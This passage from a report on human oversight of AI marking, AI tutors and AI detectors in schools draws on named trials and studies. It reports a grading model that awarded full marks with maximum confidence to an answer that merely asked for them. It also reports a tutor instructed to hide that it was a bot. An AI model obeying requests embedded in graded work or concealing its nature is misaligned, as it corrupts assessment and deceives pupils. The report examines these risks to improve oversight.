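In a much smaller experiment, *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese high-school pupils before seeing an AI's score, confidence and explanation. They could then change their marks. The trainees' average agreement with the official marks, measured by kappa, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' rose from 0.71 to 0.77, which could be chance with only five people.

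The AI alone scored 0.73 on these essays. Trainees who used it did better than before but worse than if they had copied its marks, while the experienced teachers may have improved on its marks. The experiment had no group that took a second look without AI, so part of the gain could come from looking twice. The researchers also did not plant any wrong marks, and they say they still need to find out when unreliable AI feedback misleads people.

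### Indirect evidence from medicine

Researchers have studied the problem more closely in medicine, though this is only indirect evidence about teachers. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a task fairly similar to giving an essay a mark out of 100. Two weeks later the experts did it again with an AI's estimate to look at. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon their own correct one. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

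The experts made half of their estimates under time pressure. This did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the AI's influence. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. If teachers are similar, new teachers marking to a deadline most need safeguards against being swayed by the AI's mark.

Teachers could miss more errors if the AI gives a convincing reason for its mark. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. But physicians who had been right without AI resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, compared with 92% when they saw no supporting source. The physicians judged for themselves whether the sources supported the advice, so the difference may partly reflect how persuasive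 the whole answer was.

Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. They did best when they saw the AI's explanations, but even then they recovered from fewer than half of its wrong answers.

Experts can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without them. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct this, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

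### What happens in practice

Experienced markers can find it hard to stop marking answers themselves. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants knew their job was to oversee the AI and had only about 15 seconds per answer, yet most began by marking every answer and comparing their result with the AI's points. Several felt useless, bored or stressed.

Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons beside each answer when they designed a better screen, because the buttons invited people to mark everything again. All four wanted ways to sort or group the answers so they could start with the important ones. One participant had looked for answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and found the work more satisfying. If this is typical, reviewers will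 look harder for marks that are too low than for marks that are too high.

The best-documented trial in schools is a seven-week pilot of a platform called Colleague AI in Washington State, described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It involved 19 teachers in 33 classrooms, whose pupils submitted 936 pieces of work. In the typical classroom, the AI graded 92% of submissions. Teachers liked its comments as a first draft but distrusted its scores. One teacher set a task worth 10 points and found that the AI had marked some pupils out of 20. Others saw it deduct points for things not in the rubric. Among the 13 teachers who returned surveys, 18% called the feedback incorrect or misleading and another 24% found it vague or unhelpful.

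These teachers caught some conspicuous errors. A teacher can notice a mark out of 20 on a 10-point task without reading the work, but would have to read it to see that a 13 should be a 16. The pilot could not show how many errors of this less obvious kind got through. It relied on teachers' own reports and the platform's logs, with no classroom observation, as Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, a fuller account of the pilot. Their team includes staff of the company behind the platform.

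Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British colleges and universities, began a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025 and required a person to oversee all AI marking and feedback. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two problems. The AI's feedback could steer educators' judgement when they were supposed to be reviewing it critically, especially as it looked like a complete evaluation of the work. They might also only skim the work and the feedback before clicking "next". The evidence comes from the experience of people doing the job, and Jisc gives no figures for either problem.

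The most encouraging results come from a randomised trial at an American university with 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026). In one condition, the assistants saw a suggested comment and the AI's verdict on every rubric item, such as whether the student had explained who bears the burden of a tax. They changed 11.3% of these verdicts and approved the rest. On a separate sample of 60 essays, the AI disagreed with an expert about 15% of the time. The assistants evidently didn't approve every verdict automatically, but these figures don't show whether they changed the right ones.

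Several things in this trial made checking easier. The rubrics were detailed, the software highlighted the sentences behind each verdict, and the final comment boxes stayed empty until the assistants filled them. The assistants also said they formed their own judgment before looking at the AI's verdict. Even so, they changed more than four verdicts per essay on one assignment and fewer than one on the next. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, though the assistants may also have begun to check less carefully.

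### Review and the time it takes

The assistants took about as long to mark with the AI as without it, but comments were nearly twice as long with it. Students also made better revisions, at least according to an AI scorer that worked in the same way as the marking tool.

The central difficulty with reviewing AI marks is that the teacher has to read and judge the essay to know whether the mark is right, which is a large part of marking. Suppose an essay takes ten minutes to mark, six for reading and judging and four for writing comments. If the AI drafts the comments, the teacher saves at most four minutes per essay, or nearly 11 hours over 160 essays. The other 16 hours go on reading and judging, and she can save them only by not reading the essays properly.

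Jisc doubts that reviewers skim AI output just out of laziness. Colleges joined its pilot to reduce workload, which makes sense only if staff can trust the output to some extent. A reviewer who checks everything carefully has good reason to ask what the AI is for. If a school buys a marking tool to save time and then tells teachers to review every mark thoroughly, teachers can't fully meet both aims and will probably give up thoroughness first.

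### Checking 20 essays out of 160

A teacher could save time by re-marking only some of the essays. Suppose that an AI has marked 160, that eight of the marks are badly wrong, and that she picks 20 essays at random and marks them herself. The number of bad marks she can expect to find is:

20 × 8/160 = 1

She will find none if all eight are among the 140 essays that she leaves alone. The chance of this is:

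140/160 × 139/159 × 138/158 × … × 133/153 ≈ 0.33

So a third of the time she finds nothing wrong and may conclude that the tool is fine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the eight, she would have to re-mark 49 essays. These figures assume that she recognises a bad mark when she re-marks the essay. She is more likely to do so if she hides the AI's marks while she works.

Random checking is better for judging the tool than for protecting individual pupils. Even when the teacher finds one bad mark, an average of seven others go uncorrected. But if ten teachers use the same tool with similar classes and each re-mark 20 essays, together they can expect to find about ten bad marks and will almost certainly find some. They may then see what the errors have in common, but only if somebody in the school or district collects the results.

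### Letting the AI choose which essays to check

With confidence routing, the software sends a person the scripts that the AI marked with the lowest confidence. If low confidence is a good guide to errors, 20 essays chosen this way should contain more wrong marks than 20 chosen at random.

How many more depends on how well the confidence scores separate right marks from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, which is the chance that the AI was more confident about a randomly chosen right mark than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven LLMs decided whether science answers met a rubric and rated their own confidence. The best-calibrated model had an average AUC of 0.67.

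The table applies this to the 160 essays. It assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong marks follow bell curves of the same width, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| How the teacher gets her 20 essays | Bad marks among them, on average | Chance that she misses all eight |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 33% |
| Lowest confidence, AUC of 0.67 | about 2 | about 7% |
| Lowest confidence, AUC of 0.8 | about 4 | under 1% |
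| Perfect confidence scores | 8 | 0% |

Routing with an AUC of 0.67 catches twice as many bad marks as picking at random, for the same amount of marking, but still misses about six of the eight. On the university essays that Corsi and colleagues studied, the models' confidence ratings were uninformative, so routing by them would do no better than chance.

The confidence scores are also mostly high. In the tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the scores from the two main methods were above 0.8. A teacher who checked only marks with confidence scores below 0.5 would review almost none of them.

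Systems built to decide which answers to pass to a teacher can do better. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) trained one, *CHiL(L)Grader*, that marked 35–65% of short answers by itself with a kappa of at least 0.80 and passed the rest to people. *CHiLLER* (2026) tested a similar system on 180 answers. The AI's grade exactly matched the human one on 82% of the answers it kept, compared with 35% of those it passed to a teacher. That sorting is useful, but nearly a fifth of the grades that no teacher would check still differed from the human ones.

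These systems need answers that people have already marked, both to train the AI and to decide how much confidence is enough. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes the second step. In *CHiLLER*, the AI's confidence was much more reliable for some courses than for others. One version of the system, which had too little training on the course, gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that just asked for full marks.

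If a tool undervalues plain writing, it may give Ruth's plainly written essay a 13 with high confidence, and routing will never send the essay to a teacher. Routing may therefore give the least protection to pupils against whom a tool is consistently biased.

A school can instead choose essays for teachers to review by how much an error would matter. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks on handwritten university exams. The totals correlated at 0.97 and the AI's marks averaged only 0.68 higher, but a difference that small can still change the grade of a student near a boundary. The study recommends that people decide those students' grades. This method needs no confidence scores, but it is more likely to catch small errors near a boundary than large ones far from it. If the boundary is at 16 and the teacher checks only marks of 15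 to 17, she won't check Ruth's 13.

### Six ways to organise the review

The table compares six designs for a batch of 160 essays.

| Design | Marking that people do | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher marks first, then sees the AI's mark | All 160 | The AI's errors and some of her own | Errors that she and the AI share |
| A second teacher marks blind, without seeing any earlier mark | All 160, on top of the first teacher's review | AI errors that the first teacher accepted | Errors that both teachers make |
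| Random audit | 20 | A tool that is often wrong | Most individual errors |
| Confidence routing | 20, plus earlier marking to set it up | Errors about which the AI is unsure | Confident errors |
| The AI checks human marks | All 160, plus those it flags | Slips by a tired or careless teacher | Errors that the AI shares |
| Pupils appeal | Only the work that pupils question | Errors that a pupil notices and disputes | Generous marks, and harsh ones that nobody questions |

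Marking first deals most directly with anchoring, because the teacher has her own mark before she sees the AI's. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back the AI's decision until the end for this reason. In Jisc's pilot, a lighter version called dual marking worked well. The educator reads the work and makes brief notes on its overall quality before looking at the AI's feedback. The AI then uses the notes to write a second draft. This saves writing time but little reading time. The teacher can still give up a correct mark after seeing the AI's, as some of the pathologists did with their estimates.

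Blind second marking is the most expensive design, and few schools could afford it for ordinary homework. It makes more sense for work that counts towards a certificate, or for a small sample. Hiding where marks come from can also be useful. In *Human or AI?*, Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) showed 33 teachers in Singapore three unlabelled sets of scores for students' design work: one from an AI, one from teaching assistants and one averaging the two. The teachers generally preferred the assistants' scores on six of the ten pieces. The label "AI" could not have influenced their choice, though their preference doesn't prove that the assistants' scores were better.

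The University of Cambridge suggests using AI to check human marks. This keeps the teacher's judgement independent, but she still has to mark every essay. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes a similar check and says the AI could also draft an explanation of each mark after the teacher has decided on it. That could save her some writing time without influencing the mark.

Appeals require the least work from teachers because pupils, who know what they wrote, do the checking. Swanson (2026), an American engineering teacher, describes in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* how pupils lost points because a screenshot had cut off the edge of their work or their writing was too faint for the software. Swanson gave the points back after they complained. Pupils also seem more willing to tell a teacher that "the AI got this wrong" than that the teacher did. *Integrating LLMs for Grading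 and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that appeals also exposed weaknesses in AI grading in a university computing course.

But pupils have little reason to appeal against a mark that is too high, and many won't question one that is too low. Pupils with confident parents will probably appeal more often, so a school that relied on appeals might correct errors mainly for children who already have an advantage. Whoever hears the appeal should mark the work afresh, because rereading the AI's mark and reasons first may anchor the teacher to that mark again.

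For ordinary schoolwork, a reasonable arrangement might combine a random audit, a check of marks near important boundaries and an easy way to appeal. This would take far less work than reading everything, and each part would miss different errors. For a mark that decides a pupil's certificate or next school, the evidence supports having a person mark first, even if the AI then saves hardly any time.

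### Who wrote the feedback

Swanson's tool could once send a grade and comment straight to a pupil. A pupil thanked him for an encouraging comment that had led the pupil to redo an assignment, but Swanson had not written or seen it. The comment contained no errors, yet the pupil believed a teacher had read the work and thought well of it. Swanson removed the feature in April 2026 and now reviews every draft before it goes out.

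It isn't clear how much a teacher must do before such a comment counts as her own. Teachers reused stock comments long before LLMs, and few people would call that dishonest. In the trial by Lu and colleagues, assistants could choose between AI suggestions and comments that instructors had supplied from earlier years. They adopted about 4,500 suggestions in total and edited only 806 of them (18%). They didn't write the rest, but if they had read the essay and agreed with the comment, the judgement was still theirs.

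On this view, a teacher can take responsibility for feedback she did not write, as long as she has read the pupil's work closely enough to know that the feedback is right. Swanson writes that software can "propose a judgment" but cannot "own one". A teacher who approves 160 comments in 40 minutes has not formed the judgements they express, even if every comment is accurate, and putting her name on them misleads pupils about who has read their work.

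Pupils may care as much about their teachers seeing their work as about accurate marks. Liu and colleagues report that pupils in the Washington pilot liked quick feedback but wanted their teachers to see their work. An instructor who tried the marking tool in *CoGrader* (2025) warned that unedited AI comments could seem generic and make students feel that nobody had given their hard work proper attention.

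Telling pupils how AI is used in marking helps, if the statement is specific and true. Swanson recommends saying plainly that an AI drafts the comments and grades and that the teacher reviews them, rather than saying "AI may be used". A school that checks only a sample would have to say so, which is more awkward but gives pupils a reason to question a mark that looks wrong.

Pupils' questions also show whether a teacher has judged the work herself. In the Washington pilot, some pupils in an English class could not understand why the AI's comments were so positive when the score was low, and they asked their teacher what the grade meant. A teacher who had only approved the AI's output would have to read the essays before she could answer.

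## Supervising AI tutors

A teacher can check an AI's mark before releasing it, but an AI tutor's mistakes, such as the wrong algebra step that Ruth learned, reach pupils immediately. If the tutor sends each of thirty pupils one message a minute, it sends 900 messages in half an hour, more than any teacher could read as they arrive.

An AI tutor can do harm without making an error. Suppose it gives Ruth a correct, well-explained answer before she has tried the problem. She misses the practice she needed, but a teacher who read the conversation later would find nothing to correct, and Ruth might well think the lesson was a success. The harm may only show when she has to solve a similar problem alone.

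Schools also get little help from the law here, since the European Commission's draft guidelines leave most AI tutors outside the high-risk category.

### Before, during and after the conversation

In the strictest form of supervision, a person reviews each message the AI drafts, then sends it, edits it or writes a different one. The reviewer can catch a wrong explanation before the pupil reads it, but the pupil has to wait, and one adult can follow only a few conversations.

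With live alerts and dashboards, the tutor runs by itself while the teacher watches a summary of the class. She might see that one pupil has been stuck for six minutes and another keeps asking for the answer, and go over to them while they are still working. In universities, AI teaching assistants can also pass difficult or personal questions to a human, according to the OECD's *Generative AI as a teaching assistant* (2026). However, if the tutor taught a pupil the wrong step and then accepted answers that used it, the dashboard would show her making good progress.

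A teacher who reads transcripts afterwards can't prevent an error but may still be able to correct it. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper on primary mathematics, recommends that teachers use the logs to judge how pupils are thinking and to plan later lessons. Ruth's teacher could reteach the step on Tuesday if Ruth's transcript is among those she reads.

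People can also set limits on an AI tutor before pupils use it. They can give it the correct solutions, tell it to offer hints rather than answers, or restrict it to one topic. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI mentoring for disadvantaged pupils. The mentor's designers ruled out giving answers, kept the conversation on strategy and reflection, and set rules for when to involve a person. Such limits apply to every pupil at once, including those working at home late in the evening. But they only cover problems that someone has foreseen, and an LLM does not always follow its instructions.

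### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports the best test of approval in schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is an LLM that Google trained further for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools.

On Eedi, pupils work through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave a prewritten hint to 91 of the pupils and opened a chat for the other 74. It chose at random for each chat whether a tutor would write the messages alone or supervise LearnLM. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind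 it, and drafted each reply. The tutor then had to revise the draft until she would be happy to send it as her own.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, and the share rises to 76.4% with edits of only one or two characters, which nearly always removed or changed an emoji. The main reasons for the 926 edits and rewrites were:

- **Pace (44.3%).** LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, and the tutor let her move on.
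- **Clarity (33.6%).** The tutor made the message more accurate or fitted it better to the problem.
- **Tone (19.5%).** The tutor made it sound warmer or less artificial.

All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned pace. One described pupils getting so frustrated by the questions that they lost interest in the problem.

The tutors reported no harmful content and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM misstated which answer the pupil had chosen, and another contained a stray word of Chinese. However, the tutors seem to have looked for errors only in the drafts they had changed. The count would then miss any mistake that a tutor approved without noticing, so LearnLM's true error rate may be higher than 0.1%.

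The pupils did well. These success rates take account of their earlier performance:

| | Hint written in advance | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

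Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints at correcting mistakes. The last row is the most interesting because it covers a new topic that pupils faced without help. Supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The LearnLM team estimated a 93.6% probability that the advantage was real. This is promising, but the trial could not measure the effect of using LearnLM for months, because pupils answered the new question on the same day and each pupil in the tutoring group could have both kinds of session.

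The trial also could not show that LearnLM is safe without a supervisor, because every pupil used it with one. The results measure how LearnLM and a qualified teacher performed together. A typical session had about eight turns, and tutors changed roughly a quarter of the drafts, so they probably stepped in once or twice per session. Nobody knows how many pupils would have given up if LearnLM had kept questioning them. The task also suited an AI tutor unusually well, since every question had one right answer and the platform had already diagnosed the mistake. The LearnLM team acknowledge that the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history or literature.

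Most of the edits concerned pace and tone, though, and the model is old. A newer model might do just as well on these questions without supervision. A trial could test this by checking every message in half of the sessions and only a sample in the rest, with someone ready to step in.

The tutors' presence also made it easier to defend concealing the AI during sessions. LearnLM was instructed to use a human-sounding name and not to let pupils know that it was a bot. The researchers had told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but pupils saw the same screen in both kinds of session. A pupil who believes she is talking to a teacher is at least partly right if a teacher has approved every message, but without the teacher the same instructions would simply deceive her.

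### A plain chatbot and one with guardrails

In the field experiment in Türkiye that the OECD cites, only pupils who had used a plain chatbot showed the 17% drop after losing access to GPT-4. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large high school in autumn 2023. They assigned each class to a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version with guardrails, or course books and notes with no AI.

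Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice question. The version with guardrails had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer. The approximate average scores were:

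| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI available | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The guardrails prevented the harm but did not improve exam scores, even though practice scores had more than doubled. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success.

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But pupils' exam results did not clearly depend on how often it had been wrong about the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used it as a crutch. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" Current models make far fewer mathematical errors, but that would not stop pupils from using them this way and might encourage it, because a chatbot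 that is always right is easier to rely on.

Supervision in the room did not prevent it either. A teacher and another member of staff attended every session to make sure that pupils did not open other websites or applications, but the plain chatbot still lowered pupils' exam scores. The pupils did not report a problem, because those with the plain chatbot did not think that they had learned less. Those whose chatbot had guardrails wrongly thought that they had done better in the exam than they would have otherwise.

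The researchers could see the harm because they tested pupils without AI and had classes to compare. A school can easily do the first with five questions on paper at the end of the week. The teacher can't tell from a low score whether the AI tutor caused it, but a large gap between practice scores and paper scores would be a good reason to read some transcripts.

### The Stanford review of November 2026

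Later trials have not all found that guardrails help. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a research review by Stanford University's SCALE group, found some uses of AI more promising than others, with caveats on almost all of them, as Schwartz reported in Education Week (*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, 2026). By the end of June 2026, the group had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education. It judged that 52 of them, all randomised trials or studies with a carefully chosen comparison group, gave strong evidence of cause and effect.

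Many of the other papers describe how people use AI and don't try to measure its effects, so they are not necessarily poor. The 52 papers include 42 on tools for pupils or students and 12 on tools for educators (two count as both). Most of the newest studies took place in universities, and only five of the new studies on student tools were in American schools. The collection is mostly preprints, and an LLM did the first round of screening, so some good studies may be missing.

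In their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when pupils use it to understand material than when it does their work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning. They found no evidence yet of long-term gains. Pupils' opinions are also a poor guide to what helps them learn. In one trial, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England understood and remembered texts better after taking notes than after using a chatbot alone, but preferred the chatbot.

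The review describes a trial of guardrails by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German pupils either an ordinary chatbot or one that also prompted them about study strategies or the value of the subject, and found no significant difference in what they learned. Walker and colleagues suggest that the substance of the guidance matters more than whether a company calls its product a tutor. The tutor in Türkiye had notes from the pupils' own teachers, whereas the prompts in the German trial added nothing about the physics or English the pupils were studying.

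Oreopoulos and colleagues ran the largest recent school trial in the review, with 6,997 American pupils aged about 11 to 14. Adding an AI tutor to mathematics software slowed practice and did not improve pupils' results on a later test overall. It helped with one practised item, but only when the software required pupils to get three questions right in a row before moving on. That rule is also a built-in limit, which makes asking for the answer a less useful way to finish without changing the AI's messages.

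None of the 52 studies compares the same AI tutor with and without a person approving its messages. The closest is a trial of writing feedback with about 19,000 pupils in Brazil. AI feedback improved the pupils' essays. Adding human graders did not improve the essays further, although pupils thought the feedback was better with them. The system predates current LLMs and gave feedback on essays rather than tutoring through conversation, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding a person always helps.

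### Human tutors working with AI

*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a separate Stanford brief and describes the human tutor's involvement as a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. The trials of such tutoring suggest that what the tutor does matters a good deal.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that suggests replies to human tutors as they chat with pupils. The tutor presses a button to get suggestions and can edit, regenerate or ignore them. Pupils never see the tool. The researchers based the suggestions on what experienced teachers said when asked to explain their thinking aloud. They randomly assigned 388 tutors to have the tool and 395 to work without it. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (aged about 8 to 12) in a southern US district over about seven weeks in spring 2024. The district had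 chosen all of these pupils because they were behind in their schoolwork.

Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, while the best tutors gained little. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often gave generic praise. The tool had no significant effect on end-of-year mathematics scores, but most pupils switched between tutors with and without it, so the trial was unlikely to detect one.

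Checking suggestions takes hardly any extra effort in this design, because tutors have to read them to use them. Some tutors found suggestions "too smart" for the pupil's age and simplified them. But the weaker tutors gained most from the tool, and they are presumably also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion.

Supervision can go wrong, as in a trial by Sungu and colleagues (also described by Walker and colleagues) that gave teachers in Türkiye a general AI assistant for a semester. The teachers mostly used it to produce materials, which they accepted with little revision. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the lower-performing teachers. The two trials differ in too many ways to show why their results differed. One plausible reason is that three short replies to a pupil's mistake are much easier to judge than a whole worksheet.

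The AI can also run the practice while human tutors decide whom to help. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, tried this with 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at an American school. In autumn, the pupils worked on their own with IXL, practice software that chooses questions to suit each pupil. In spring, university students joined them by video twice a week as tutors. Pupils who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test got tutors who visited them in turn without waiting for a request, while those above it got a tutor who came when they asked.

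In spring, pupils near the median spent 25% more time on task than in autumn, improved 36% more in the skills they practised and grew 61% more on a standardised test. Every pupil had access to human tutors that term, so other changes between the terms could explain part of these gains. At the median, the researchers found no significant difference between proactive help and help on request. The pupils furthest behind seemed to gain more from proactive help, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.065). If this holds up, a school could save its tutors' time by letting stronger pupils ask for help, but tutors would still need to approach weaker pupils.

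Live information can help a class teacher make similar choices. In a 2018 trial with 286 American pupils, Holstein and colleagues gave teachers smart glasses that showed who was struggling with tutoring software. The teachers gave those pupils more of their attention, and the gap between weaker and stronger pupils narrowed. Reports that arrive later may do less. Lim and colleagues gave teachers AI summaries of pupils' assignments for eight weeks. The pupils completed more work but did not score higher. Walker and colleagues summarise both trials.

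### Teacher minutes per pupil

After their trial, the LearnLM team ran a small simulation to see how many conversations a tutor could handle at once. Six tutors worked while six others played pupils and opened a new conversation every minute until the tutor could not cope. Tutors managed 2.3 conversations at once when they wrote everything themselves and 3.5 when they approved LearnLM's drafts. But the supervised conversations took longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, so the number per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. This meant each conversation took about 15 seconds less of the tutor's time. The simulation did not measure how carefully tutors were reading when they reached their limit.

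The table estimates how much adult time each form of supervision would take if thirty pupils chatted with an AI tutor for half an hour. The first row uses that simulation, and the next two use the staffing Gurung and colleagues report. The assumptions in the other rows are only plausible guesses.

| Form of supervision | Assumption | Minutes per pupil | Total for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every message | One adult follows 3.5 conversations | 8.6 | 4 hours 17 minutes |
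| Visiting pupils in turn | One adult for four pupils | 7.5 | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Helping on request | One adult for ten pupils | 1 to 3 | 30 to 90 minutes |
| Reading every transcript afterwards | Five minutes each | 5 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Responding to live alerts | Six pupils need three minutes each | 0.6 | 18 minutes |
| Reading three transcripts afterwards | Five minutes each | 0.5 | 15 minutes |
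| Writing solutions and limits beforehand | One hour, shared by four classes | 0.5 | 15 minutes |

Approving every message would take nearly nine adults:

30 pupils / 3.5 conversations per adult ≈ 8.6 adults

Supervision becomes more realistic if pupils chat only after a mistake, as they do on Eedi. If each pupil had two short conversations, the class would have 60, and supervising them at 41 an hour would take about an hour and a half of adult time. Three adults could manage that in a half-hour session, and they could work remotely for several schools, but an ordinary school with one teacher per class could not manage it.

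One teacher has at most a minute per pupil in that half hour, even if she does nothing else. The last three rows all fit within that limit, but where the average is 0.6 minutes per pupil, 24 pupils get no attention from her at all. Outside the lesson, preparing the limits and reading three transcripts takes half an hour per class, or two and a half hours a week for a teacher with five classes that each use the tutor once a week. Built-in limits are the only form of supervision that takes less work per pupil as more classes use them, so it makes sense for a district or a group of schools to write and test them together. Individual teachers can then spend their time on alerts, a few transcripts and a short test without AI.

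### When a pupil needs a person at once

A trained member of staff needs to know immediately if a pupil tells an AI tutor that she is harming herself, being abused or planning to hurt someone. Checking a weekly sample of transcripts is far too slow. Under England's product safety standards, AI tutors should send alerts in such cases, but these protect the pupil only if somebody is there to receive them.

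The tutor's built-in limits also matter, because a rule that works well in an algebra lesson may be wrong when a pupil discloses harm. LearnLM was instructed to acknowledge the concerns of a pupil who went off topic and perhaps to try simple questions to get her back on track. That is reasonable if she is talking about football, but if she has just written that she cut herself last night, the tutor should stop the lesson, respond kindly, tell her how to reach a person now and alert the school. In the trial, a qualified teacher was reading every message and could have taken over.

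Software that looks for disclosures will sometimes flag a pupil who is writing about *Romeo and Juliet* and miss one who describes her situation indirectly. Making it more sensitive produces more false alarms, and staff who get many may start to skim them. For possible disclosures of self-harm, a school should probably accept many false alarms and send the alerts to a small safeguarding team rather than to a teacher in the middle of a lesson.

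Supervision is harder in the evening, when many AI tutors are available to pupils at home but no staff are on duty. A school can pay for staff cover, switch the tutor off overnight, or have it tell pupils plainly that nobody at the school will see their message until morning and give them the number of a crisis line or the emergency services. Pupils should also know from the start that staff may read their conversations. Some will then tell the tutor less, but a pupil who thought she was confiding in private may feel betrayed when a teacher approaches her about what she wrote.

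## Using AI detectors as evidence of cheating

Teachers use AI detectors to look for misconduct by pupils, rather than for mistakes by the software, as they do when checking a marking tool or an AI tutor. If the detector is wrong, the pupil has to explain herself. More than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used a detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to a national poll cited in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). The AI Act gives European schools little help with detectors, since the Commission's draft guidelines leave checks on homework out of the high-risk category. Much therefore depends on how the teacher interprets a detector's score.

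### What a score measures

Developers typically build a detector by training software to tell essays by people from essays by LLMs. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two main ways of doing this. Some detectors measure chosen features, particularly perplexity, which is how unpredictable the words are to a language model. LLMs tend to produce likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. Other detectors use a language model trained further to pick out the relevant features itself, which usually works slightly better but makes the result harder to explain. Either kind can fail on text unlike its training examples. In Hao's tests, detectors trained on essays from older GPT models generally performed poorly on essays from GPT-5, although a detector trained on essays from all the models did well.

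A detector gave Ruth's English coursework a score of 80%. The score would be an estimate of how likely it is that AI generated the text if the detector was GPTZero, or roughly the share of the text attributed to AI if it was Turnitin, but in neither case would it be the probability that Ruth cheated.

A detector's score may not behave like a probability, even if it is presented as one. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found the cut-off that best separated human from AI writing for each of four detectors on six kinds of text. For RoBERTa, a free detector, the best cut-off was above 0.96 for all six kinds, so a score of 0.8 counted as human. For the commercial detector Pangram, the best cut-off on restaurant reviews was about 0.002, so a score of 0.01 counted as AI.

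A score also doesn't show whether a pupil broke the school's rules. If Ruth's teacher lets pupils polish their sentences with AI, the detector may correctly flag her wording even though she has done nothing wrong.

### The base-rate calculation

How far a teacher can trust a flag depends partly on how many pupils are using AI to write their essays. Suppose that pupils hand in 1,000 essays, that AI wrote 10% of them, and that the detector catches 80% of those. It correctly flags 80 essays. The other 900 are by pupils, and with a false positive rate of 1% it wrongly flags nine:

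900 × 0.01 = 9

9 / (80 + 9) ≈ 10%

So one in ten flagged essays was written by a human, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human writing. The table shows the same calculation with a higher false positive rate, and with only 2% of the essays written by AI.

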